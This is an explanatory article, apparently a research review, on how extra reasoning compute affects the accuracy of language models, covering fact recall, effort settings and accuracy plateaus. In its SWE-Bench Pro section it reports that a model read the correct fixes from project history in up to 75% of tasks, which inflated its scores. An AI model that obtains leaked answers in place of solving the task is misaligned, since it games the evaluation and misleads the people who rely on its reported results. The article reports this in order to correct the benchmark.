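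At the top effort settings of later models, each step up adds about one point. GPT-5.5 scored 56% at high effort and 57% at extra high in Artificial Analysis' April results. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a late 2026 version that removed questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77%, 78% and 79% at its three highest settings. Its wrong answers stayed at about 12% or 13%, so more effort did not make it guess more. The previous release, Fable 5.1, scored 67% at maximum effort on the easier version in the September results. The new release therefore improved the score by at least 12 points, far more than a step up in effort did.

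Recent training has also made some models much better at declining to answer. Of the questions it does not get right, Gemini 4 Carbon answers only 4% wrongly, compared with 82% for GPT-5 at high effort on the older version. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, though. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to a model with only a billion parameters, which presumably declined nearly every question.

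### An information ceiling

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also prove a limit on what extra computation can do. They consider "arbitrary facts", an idealised kind of question taken from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Each question has m possible answers, all equally likely in advance, and knowing the answer to one question does not help answer another. For example, knowing a million people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's.

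Let A be the true answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while working on the question, and R the final response. Any method that uses only the model, whether one long chain of thought or a thousand votes, then follows the chain

A → M → T → R

The truth can affect the weights through the training data. After training, each prompt depends only on the question and the text so far, and each reply depends only on the prompt and the model. So the text in T would give no further evidence about A to someone who already knew the model completely.

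Mutual information, written I(A; M), measures in bits how much knowing M reduces uncertainty about A on average. One bit halves the number of equally likely answers. The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem which states that no step along such a chain can add information about its starting point:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. At the start, the uncertainty about A is log₂(m) bits, and the response can remove at most I(A; M) of them. What remains can be no more than one bit for whether the response is right, plus log₂(m) bits in the cases where it is not. Rearranging gives

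P(right) ≤ (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂(m)

Suppose a question asks for the day someone took office, and there are 1,024 possible days, so that log₂(m) is 10. If the weights contain no information about the date, accuracy cannot exceed 10%. This bound is loose, since a random guess would be right only 0.1% of the time. If the weights contain 3 bits on average, the bound rises to 40%. They might contain the exact date for 30% of such questions and nothing for the rest, and accuracy would then be about 30%. Or they might always narrow the date to 128 days, and accuracy would then be less than 1%.

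The same ceiling sets a minimum for wrong answers. With a ceiling of 40%, a model that answers half the questions must get at least 10% of all questions wrong, and one that answers 90% must get at least 50% wrong. The experiments, not the theorem, show that longer thinking makes a model answer more often.

### What the ceiling does not explain

The theorem bounds accuracy by how much information the weights contain, not by how well the model uses it. If the weights contained all 10 bits about the date, the bound would allow perfect accuracy, yet the model could still fail to produce the answer. The bound is also the same for ten tokens as for ten million, so it can't explain why a curve flattens at one point rather than another. Calculating the bound for a real model requires an estimate of I(A; M), which the experiments don't provide.

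Mutual information also does not account for the computation needed to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no information in the classical sense but makes the message useful to a reader with limited computing power, so computation can "create usable information". *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning adds no information with an unlimited computing budget but brings a practical gain with a finite one.

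This is why Zhao, Hooi and Ng separate information-limited questions from compute-limited ones, on which more thinking can still help. Many questions are a mixture. In FRAMES, recalling when Picasso died may be information-limited, while matching the year to an album is compute-limited, which would explain why thinking helped more on FRAMES than on SimpleQA. A flat accuracy curve alone does not show which kind a question is, because a model may store a fact but fail to recall it even with longer thinking. The Qwen3 models scored about 4% on SimpleQA with or without thinking, which suggests that they mostly lacked the facts. GPT-5's jump from 20% to 41% suggests that it stored many of them and needed a little thinking to recall them.

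### The same model with a search tool

Outside documents can increase the maximum accuracy a model can reach, because they may contain information that its weights lack. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of hard-to-find facts with a fixed collection of documents. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film discussed in a 2023 article, and the main clue is that the article's author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

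With a search tool, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as the model used more compute, and wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. Both conditions used the same model and questions, so this comparison is much better evidence than one between benchmarks. Even with only 200 questions, the gain of about 24 correct answers with search is probably not due to chance.

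It is less clear which part of the extra compute helped. Zhao, Hooi and Ng present the search condition as the compute-limited one, but a model that works for longer with a search tool can also run more searches, each of which may bring in new information. The gain could come from more documents, more thought about the same documents, or both. Putting the supporting documents in the prompt and varying only the amount of thinking would separate the two effects.

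Extended thinking does not always help, even when the prompt contains the necessary information. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on controlled worlds for which the correct answers are known. With extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on questions it could answer by reading the context carefully, but rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on questions that required it to simulate what would happen next.

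## Facts a model stores but fails to recall

A model that cannot name an award-winner may never have learned the name, or may have stored it in its weights but fail to recall it. A different prompt or a little thinking may be enough to recover a stored name, but only an outside source can supply one the model never learned. The flat curves in the 14-model study could not show which was the case for any given question.

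### Testing for stored facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model had stored a fact separately from whether it could recall it. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is probably in every large model's training data. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. They tested storage by giving the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and having it continue the text or answer a question about the missing name. For this test they switched thinking off so that the model could not work the answer out. They tested recall by asking four short questions without the article. Two asked for the bassist and two asked, in reverse, for the band.

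Each model gave eight responses to every question and passed if more of them were right than wrong. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two tests that include the article. It counts as known only if the model passes all four short questions.

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking, and 11% or 12% with thinking. Small models more often lacked the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters lacked 85% of them, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion.

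Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 85% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63% of those from the least visited. Reverse questions were also harder for nearly every model, but not when the question came with four possible answers. The models could recognise the correct answer even when they could not produce it, which suggests that the weights stored the link in both directions.

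The scoring rule makes the gap between storage and recall look larger than it is. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and the results were independent. It would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66% (0.9⁴). Results for the same fact are not independent, so the actual distortion is smaller, but comparing pass rates on single questions would still be fairer. The article may also contain clues that help a model guess.

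The effect of thinking is easier to interpret, because the same four questions and pass mark apply with thinking on and off. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that direct recall missed, but only 5% to 15% of the facts the model had not stored (the paper's main text says up to 20%). The strongest models had failed to store only 2% to 5% of the 2,150 facts, or about 40 to 110, so their recovery rate for unstored facts is based on few cases.

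Thinking might also help by making answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. Calderon and colleagues checked this by measuring how consistently each model was right. In most of the models trained to think, thinking increased the share of questions answered correctly nearly every time, which more varied guessing could not do. The larger Gemma 3 models think step by step only when prompted. When they did, they got at least one right answer more often but were less consistently right. Prompting alone may therefore not give the same benefit as training, though the model families differ in many other ways.

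A model might instead infer the answer from related facts. This is harder to rule out, because a model that has stored a fact has probably stored related ones too. But most of these questions need no chain of deductions, so recall is the simpler explanation.

### How filler text can help

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how thinking helps models recall facts. They tested three models with thinking switched on and off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B), allowing up to 100 attempts per question. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". Thinking raised coverage, the share of questions answered correctly at least once, for every model on both sets. It nearly doubled coverage for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified at larger numbers of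 attempts. Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning did not benefit more than simple ones.

When the answer is a year, high coverage after 100 attempts is weak evidence of recall, because varied guesses will often include the right year. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions from EntityQuestions that have many possible answers, such as those about authors and spouses. They also found gains on single attempts, which more varied guessing would not explain.

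One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer with only this filler as its reasoning.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler in place of reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The figures for normal thinking leave out 25 to 39 questions from each set, so the comparison is approximate, but meaningless text seems to account for most of the single-attempt gain. A likely reason is that each token's pass through the network can use the results of earlier passes, so the model may continue to search its memory whatever the words are. To test whether the model simply works better in thinking mode, the researchers also tried the sentence just once in that mode. The repeated version did better,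 which means that the extra length mattered.

One question was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. Filler of similar length also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not.

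The benefit of filler has a limit. On SimpleQA Verified, it grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily up to 16,384. These results use a summary measure that gives more weight to larger numbers of attempts:

Ω = Σ k · G(k) / Σ k

Here k runs from 1 to 100, and G(k) is the relative gain in coverage from thinking when the model gets k attempts. Because a gain at 100 attempts counts 100 times as much as a gain at one, Ω reflects the answers a model can reach more than the answers a user will usually get. On this measure, filler of any length did worse than real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must also matter.

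### Related facts as a way to the answer

When Gemini 2.5 Flash thinks about a simple question, it often lists related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered "Birendra". *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a shorter account on Google's research blog, describes the first nine kings as a "semantic warm-up" for the tenth.

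Gekhman and colleagues call this idea factual priming. To test it, they extracted the facts from each line of reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer or only repeated the question. They then switched thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model then correctly named the tenth king, whereas it named the seventh when given filler of the same length.

On both sets of questions, a short list of facts recovered most of the gain in coverage from thinking and clearly beat filler of equal length. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the list, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with normal thinking, using far fewer tokens. Some facts still mentioned the right answer without connecting it to the question, which might have acted as a hint. Removing every mention of the answer reduced the benefit, but the facts still did much better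 than filler.

Priming can also fail when the model invents the facts it lists. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 reasoning traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the listed facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this gap comes from difficulty, since hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The effect was smaller within a single question. A line fitted to the results had a slope of about 0.85, so if a question's accuracy was 50% when the facts were true, it would be roughly 42% when one was false. This still does not prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because something else may have caused both.

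Choosing only attempts whose facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This requires several attempts and a web search for each fact. A system that can run those searches could look up the answer directly, so the result is more useful for guiding training than for answering questions.

### Training a model to recall

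Reasoning models learn to think mostly by solving mathematics and programming problems, which may not teach them to retrieve stored facts well. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found limited evidence of this when they added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already think by default. Recall improved by an average of 0.8 points, while mathematics accuracy fell slightly for three of them.

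They then used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA questions, rewarding correct answers regardless of the reasoning. Its accuracy on TriviaQA questions outside the training set rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Accuracy also rose on other question sets, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, where a question combines several facts. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

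The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and not visibly better. Often the model reached the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt point out that reasoning that helps a model remember need not make sense to a human reader. Training the model to imitate its own successful reasoning, without reinforcement learning, raised its TriviaQA score only to 63.8%.

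These gains cannot all come from new facts, because the model also improved on questions from other sources. But some of the improvement may come from learning how to phrase an answer. The share of answers that exactly matched the expected wording rose by 27 points on TriviaQA, almost three times the gain under the looser scoring used above. The reward may also encourage guessing, since a wrong answer and a refusal both earn nothing for correctness. The 14-model study found that longer thinking already tends to replace refusals with wrong answers, so a practical version of this training would probably need to penalize errors.

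### Why turning thinking on helps more than extending it

Calderon, Gekhman and their colleagues mostly compared thinking with no thinking, while the flat curves in the 14-model study come from comparing longer thinking with shorter, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Recall seems to improve a lot over the first few hundred tokens and very little after that.

Ma and Hewitt found that even brief reasoning can improve recall. When they forced gpt-oss-20b to answer without thinking, it got 45.2% of the TriviaQA questions right. With thinking, it got 60.1%, using an average of only about 94 reasoning tokens. GPT-5's score on SimpleQA doubled between minimal and low effort, then stayed almost level. Filler text gave a similar curve with a later peak.

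Suppose a model has stored the answers to 60 of 100 questions and recalls 40 of them directly. If a little thinking recovers half of the other 20, accuracy rises to 50%. The model still fails to recall 10 stored answers, and it never stored the other 40. More thinking can do little for either group, so accuracy levels off at 50%, below the 60% the model could reach by recalling everything it has stored. This limit comes from how the model searches its memory, so better training could raise it without adding any facts.

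The share of facts a model stores also depends on which facts are tested. Calderon and colleagues chose facts from Wikipedia that even small models might store, whereas SimpleQA contains many obscure facts that a model is more likely to lack. The strongest models stored over 95% of the Wikipedia facts, but they may store a smaller share of what users ask about.

Most of this thinking still wastes tokens. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models needed thinking for only 10% to 20% of the facts. For the rest, either the model could recall the fact directly or thinking failed too. To save those tokens, a model would have to predict when its direct answer is likely to be wrong.

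### Supplying the facts for science questions

To solve a science problem, a model must recall the relevant facts and reason with them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, separated recall from reasoning by putting the facts in the prompt. They had DeepSeek-R1 work through each question and extracted general statements, such as definitions and mechanisms, from its reasoning, leaving out anything specific to the question. They gave these statements to two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and to versions of both that they had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about mathematics and science. The table shows accuracy on the GPQA science questions.

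| Setting | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| Original model, facts from its own reasoning | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| Original model, facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Model trained to reason | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Model trained to reason, facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5% | 54.7% |

The facts helped the original models more than training in reasoning did. For Llama, the facts alone added 15 points, the training alone added 11, and both together added 27. The two gains were roughly additive, so longer reasoning and better knowledge were not substitutes for each other here.

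To test whether the small models lacked the facts or stored them but failed to recall them, Li and colleagues used versions of the models trained only on mathematical reasoning, which should have learned little new science. When tested on the facts these versions brought up, the original models answered correctly on about as many as the trained ones did. Yet the original models scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, when the prompt contained those facts instead of facts from their own reasoning. The gain was 4.6 points for Qwen and 6.2 for Llama, nearly half the gain from DeepSeek-R1's facts on the same questions. Training in reasoning seems to help a model recall the right facts at the right time, even when the training adds no new facts.

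Choosing which facts are relevant is part of the reasoning, however. A chemistry question might involve hundreds of facts, and DeepSeek-R1 chose a handful while working out an answer, so its selection hints at a method even if no statement reveals the answer. Li and colleagues accept that the selection may narrow the search, and they treat the gain as an upper bound. A search engine would probably choose less well because it does not solve the problem first. The experiment was also not compute-matched, because the small models benefited from a large model's work on every question.

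Li and colleagues also compared effort settings on a collection of ten science benchmarks. o3-mini scored 6.8 points higher at the highest setting than at the lowest, at about 5.8 times the cost, or about 2.7 points per doubling of cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 0.35 points from more than ten times the thinking budget. Higher effort helped more on questions involving mathematics.

### Medical questions and a budget of 4,000 tokens

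In medicine, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the thinking budget directly in *m1*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to medical questions, using either 1,000 or about 23,000 examples. Accuracy on a range of medical exams rose with the budget up to about 4,000 tokens. For larger budgets, the abstract mentions a possible decline but the results section describes gains that begin to saturate, so a plateau is the safer reading.

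Forcing the models to continue by adding "Wait" improved their answers little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. One question described a girl whose kidneys had fused at their lower ends and asked which structure would stop them from rising to their normal position. The model first chose the correct answer, the inferior mesenteric artery, but after "Wait" was added, it recalled a false fact and switched to a wrong answer.

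Huang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the main bottleneck. In their clearest example, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples reasoned longest but failed because it lacked knowledge of which larger artery supplies the anterior ethmoidal artery. The same-sized model trained on 23,000 examples and the 32-billion-parameter model both answered correctly with less reasoning.

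The fact in this example may not have been missing. Both 7-billion-parameter models started from the same weights, so the extra examples may have taught the fact or only made it easier to recall. A test like that of Calderon and colleagues could distinguish these cases. The average scores don't isolate missing knowledge either. Training on 23,000 examples instead of 1,000 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 57.8% to 60.3%, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples averaged 68.2%. The larger model probably knows more medicine, but it also reasons better.

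The plateau at 4,000 tokens may come from the training data. Most of the solutions the models learned from were around 1,000 tokens long, and few exceeded 3,000. If Tillman is right about plateaus at the training limit, such models would stop benefiting from more tokens at about this point, even on questions for which they have all the facts. The best budget therefore probably depends more on these models than on medicine.

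### Separating recall and reasoning inside the network

If recall and reasoning use different parts of a network, developers might be able to improve one without using more compute for the other. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, Gao and Wu, 2026) compares quick answers with slow, reasoned ones in 15 models. It treats the quick answer as a measure of knowledge and the change after slow thinking as the contribution of reasoning. Slow thinking improved answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry but could worsen them in subjects that depend mostly on knowledge. Knowledge appeared to lie mainly in the network's lower layers, which process each token first, and reasoning in the higher ones.

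The recall results cast doubt on this division. If thinking can bring up a stored fact, some of what Yang and colleagues attribute to reasoning is knowledge. Some of the harm may also come from how they made models think slowly. The 2025 version of their paper includes a prompt that asks for repeated reflection and backtracking. In Calderon's study, prompted thinking made the Gemma 3 models less consistent.

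Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, changed the network's activity directly. As a model reads a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers averaged the activations for questions that need reasoning and subtracted the average for questions that need memory:

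r = mean(h, reasoning questions) − mean(h, memory questions)

Here h stands for the activations in one layer at the end of the question. They then added a multiple of r while the model answered:

h′ = h + α · r

A positive α moves the model towards its usual state on reasoning questions, and a negative α towards its usual state on memory questions. This uses almost no extra compute because it doesn't require the model to generate more text.

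They tried it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Moving Gemma 2 towards memory raised its accuracy on the knowledge questions in MMLU-Pro from 37.5% to 50.1%, and moving it towards reasoning raised its accuracy on the reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%. Gains were much smaller on PopQA, a purer test of factual recall. The four models improved by 0.8 to 2.2 points there and by 0.8 to 4.1 points on grade-school mathematics.

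The direction of steering depended on labels for each question's type. GPT-4o supplied these labels for MMLU-Pro. A practical system would need a router to choose the direction. Hong and colleagues also note that they studied small models and short answers, so it is unclear whether steering would help a model that already reasons at length.

### DeepSeek's lookup memory

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built a separate memory module called Engram into the network to avoid repeated work (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). An ordinary model cannot look up a familiar phrase such as "Alexander the Great", so each time the phrase appears, it has to work out over several early layers that the words refer to one person.

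Engram takes the last few tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn them into positions in a very large table. Each position holds a list of numbers learned in training. Looking up an entry takes the same small amount of work however large the table is. But the same phrase can mean different things, and two phrases can share a position, so the network also has to decide how much to trust the entry. It computes a weight between 0 and 1:

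α = σ(h · k / √d)

In this formula, h represents the context so far, k comes from the entry, d is the length of both lists, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Entries that fit the context get a high weight, and the rest get a weight near zero, so they have almost no effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token. Both had the same total parameters and used the same compute. Engram added 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 5.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 2.4 on the MATH problems. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard may be larger than the gain on MMLU because Engram's lookup leaves more of the network's layers free for other work, and an analysis of the layers supports this explanation.

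However, a memory cannot replace computation. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues varied how they divided the parameters not used for a given token between sub-networks and table entries. The models performed best when the table got about 20% to 25% of these parameters. With too few sub-networks, the model could no longer handle tasks that depend on context.

Returns from a larger table also diminish. As the table grew from about 258,000 entries to 10 million, prediction error fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the extra entries take up storage without adding computation per token. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory, outside the graphics processors that run the model, and this reduced speed by less than 3%.

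## Choosing how long to think on each question

Calderon and colleagues' recall tests showed that thinking on every question wastes tokens. The simplest router varies only how much the model thinks, without changing its knowledge. It can set the amount before the model starts or stop the model partway.

### Matching the method to the difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing a problem's difficulty helps a system use compute better. They sampled 2,048 answers to each of 500 MATH problems from a version of Google's PaLM 2, then sorted the problems into five equal groups by success rate. For each group and compute budget, they chose the method that worked best on half the problems and tested it on the other half.

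Some of the methods used a second model to score each step of a solution. Best-of-N generates N complete solutions and picks the one with the best score. Beam search scores unfinished solutions after every step and continues only those with the highest scores. On easy problems, beam search did worse as the budget grew, because it increasingly found wrong solutions that scored well, some of them padded with repetitive steps. On fairly hard problems, it consistently beat best-of-N.

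In other methods, the model revised its own answers in sequence. It did best on easy problems when it used the whole budget for revisions, and on harder problems when it mixed revisions with fresh attempts. The system also had to choose among the answers in each chain of revisions, because continuing to revise turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones.

Choosing the method based on each problem's difficulty gave results as good or nearly as good as best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 solutions per problem instead of 256. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems, and Snell and colleagues conclude that additional training would help more on those than additional inference compute.

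The saving doesn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty. A system that draws 2,048 answers to learn that 64 would be enough saves no compute. Snell and colleagues also tried estimating difficulty from the scoring model's ratings, which removes the need for an answer key but still takes 2,048 answers. Within each comparison, every problem had the same compute budget, so the saving came from changing how each problem's budget was used, not from moving compute from easy problems to hard ones. A later study, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), found that the best method also depends on the language model and the scoring model, so developers would have to repeat the tuning for each new model.

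### Effort settings and how developers train them

With current reasoning models, the user chooses an effort level and the model determines how long it thinks about each question. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, come in three sizes with about five or six effort levels each. Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels. Anthropic's developer guide, *Effort*, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects everything the model writes, including tool calls. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, but still thinks about sufficiently difficult ones.

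The reasoning effort setting may reach the model as a line of ordinary text. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the input that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash receives, which begins with "Reasoning Effort: 75" and a note that the scale runs from 1 to 100.

Training gives that line its effect. One approach is reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and charges for tokens. In simplified form,

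reward = correct − λ · tokens

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the price of a token. The developer varies the stated effort and the price together. Suppose 1,000 tokens cost 0.01 at high effort and 0.05 at low effort. Another 1,000 tokens of thinking are then worthwhile at high effort if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 1 percentage point, and at low effort only if they raise it by more than 5.

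A model that learned this rule perfectly would be an ideal router, stopping early on easy questions, where it is already right, and on hopeless ones, where more thinking won't help. Since it would stop at the same marginal gain on every question, moving tokens from one question to another could not raise its total score.

In practice, developers control the length of reasoning in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Inkling's developers used a per-token penalty of this kind, while Kimi K3's developers penalized attempts that exceeded a token budget for the problem. Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for its effort modes, each with its own length penalty and context window, and then combined them (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Kleinman, Trager and colleagues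 (2025) trained a model to use a chosen fraction of its usual number of tokens, so users don't have to guess how many a problem requires.

None of these methods guarantees that a model will solve at high effort everything it solves at low effort.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

Sun and colleagues tested this on eight models, including three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 30 AIME problems, the 198 GPQA science questions, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-sol.

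| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

When this model's effort was raised from high to extra-high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. All eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. Such losses can go unnoticed when the average score rises. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low, but failed all four medium-effort attempts at five questions that it had solved at low.

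Much of this could be chance, because each model ran each Terminal-Bench task only once per setting. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting will solve it only at the lower one a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6-sol's result changed between settings on 13 tasks, eight in one direction and five in the other. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time.

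Sun and colleagues also examined results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Each of the five models they examined still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. But chance can also produce many losses under this rule. A model with a 20% chance of success per run at both settings will solve a task at least once in four runs 59% of the time and fail all four 41% of the time, so it will seem to lose the task in 24% of comparisons. Sun and colleagues say that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, and they do not claim that higher effort made any particular task harder to solve.

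In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a task's files include the project's history, which can contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. The corrected version removes the history and restricts internet access, and on it the model scored 59.1% at both low and extra high effort. Across the seven models with a low setting, the average gain from lowest to highest effort was 29 points on the original version and 11 on the corrected one. These figures are rough because there were only 44 tasks, but part of the gain on the original version probably came from searching for the answer rather than from thinking longer.

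On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on such tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, partly because it made about twice as many calls and reread a growing record of its work each time. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier than an ideal router, which would stop early on these tasks. Turning reasoning off does not always save money either, since a model may then take many more steps. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost over four times as much.

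Results from newer models are just as uneven. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests work with company data, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, and the last increase added 1.9 to 11.5 points. Some other models' scores dipped by less than 2 points, which is within the margin of error. In *CaveBench* (2026), a 200-question test of physical reasoning, higher effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The Gemini model went from 31 right answers to 16, a drop too large to dismiss as noise. Small tests can be noisy, though. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), which gives agents 25 minutes to debug a neural network, one Claude model's two runs at medium effort scored 18% and 28%, further apart than the scores of any two effort levels.

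Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 gets most of the gain at high effort, the default, and that gains above that level are uneven. It advises developers to measure the effect on their own tasks.

### Where accuracy turns down

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where more thinking starts to lower accuracy. They used budget forcing to hold two open reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, to budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the stronger model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, gained less with each doubling of the budget. It gained 8.7 points between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, 7.3 between 4,000 and 8,000, and 1.1 between 8,000 and 16,000. Its accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On the GPQA questions, it peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and then fell to 53.1%.

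The decline is much less certain than the plateau. A fall of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem, and the fall on GPQA is about five questions out of 198. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers changed between budgets, but these counts conflict with the accuracy figures. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, they report 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers on a 60-problem test, but accuracy fell by less than one point.

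The paper's main example of overthinking has a similar flaw. According to the paper, the model correctly answers 220 to the seventh problem of AIME 2024, then changes its answer to 198 to correct for supposed overcounting. But the answers to the seventh problems on that year's two AIME exams were 540 and 699, so 220 was wrong too.

The best token budget for the MATH problems ranged from about 1,000 at the easiest level to 7,500 at the hardest, which suggests that no single budget suits them all.

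*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, provides better evidence of decline. The researchers built tasks on which they expected long reasoning to fail. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, all the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4's reasoning budget grew, its accuracy began to fall almost immediately, dropping from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

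In its reasoning text, the model gets distracted by the extra details, considers the simple, correct answer, and then returns to the details because it tries to use everything in the prompt. A related test disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One described a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, but the question was how many rooms there were. Models often recognized the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead.

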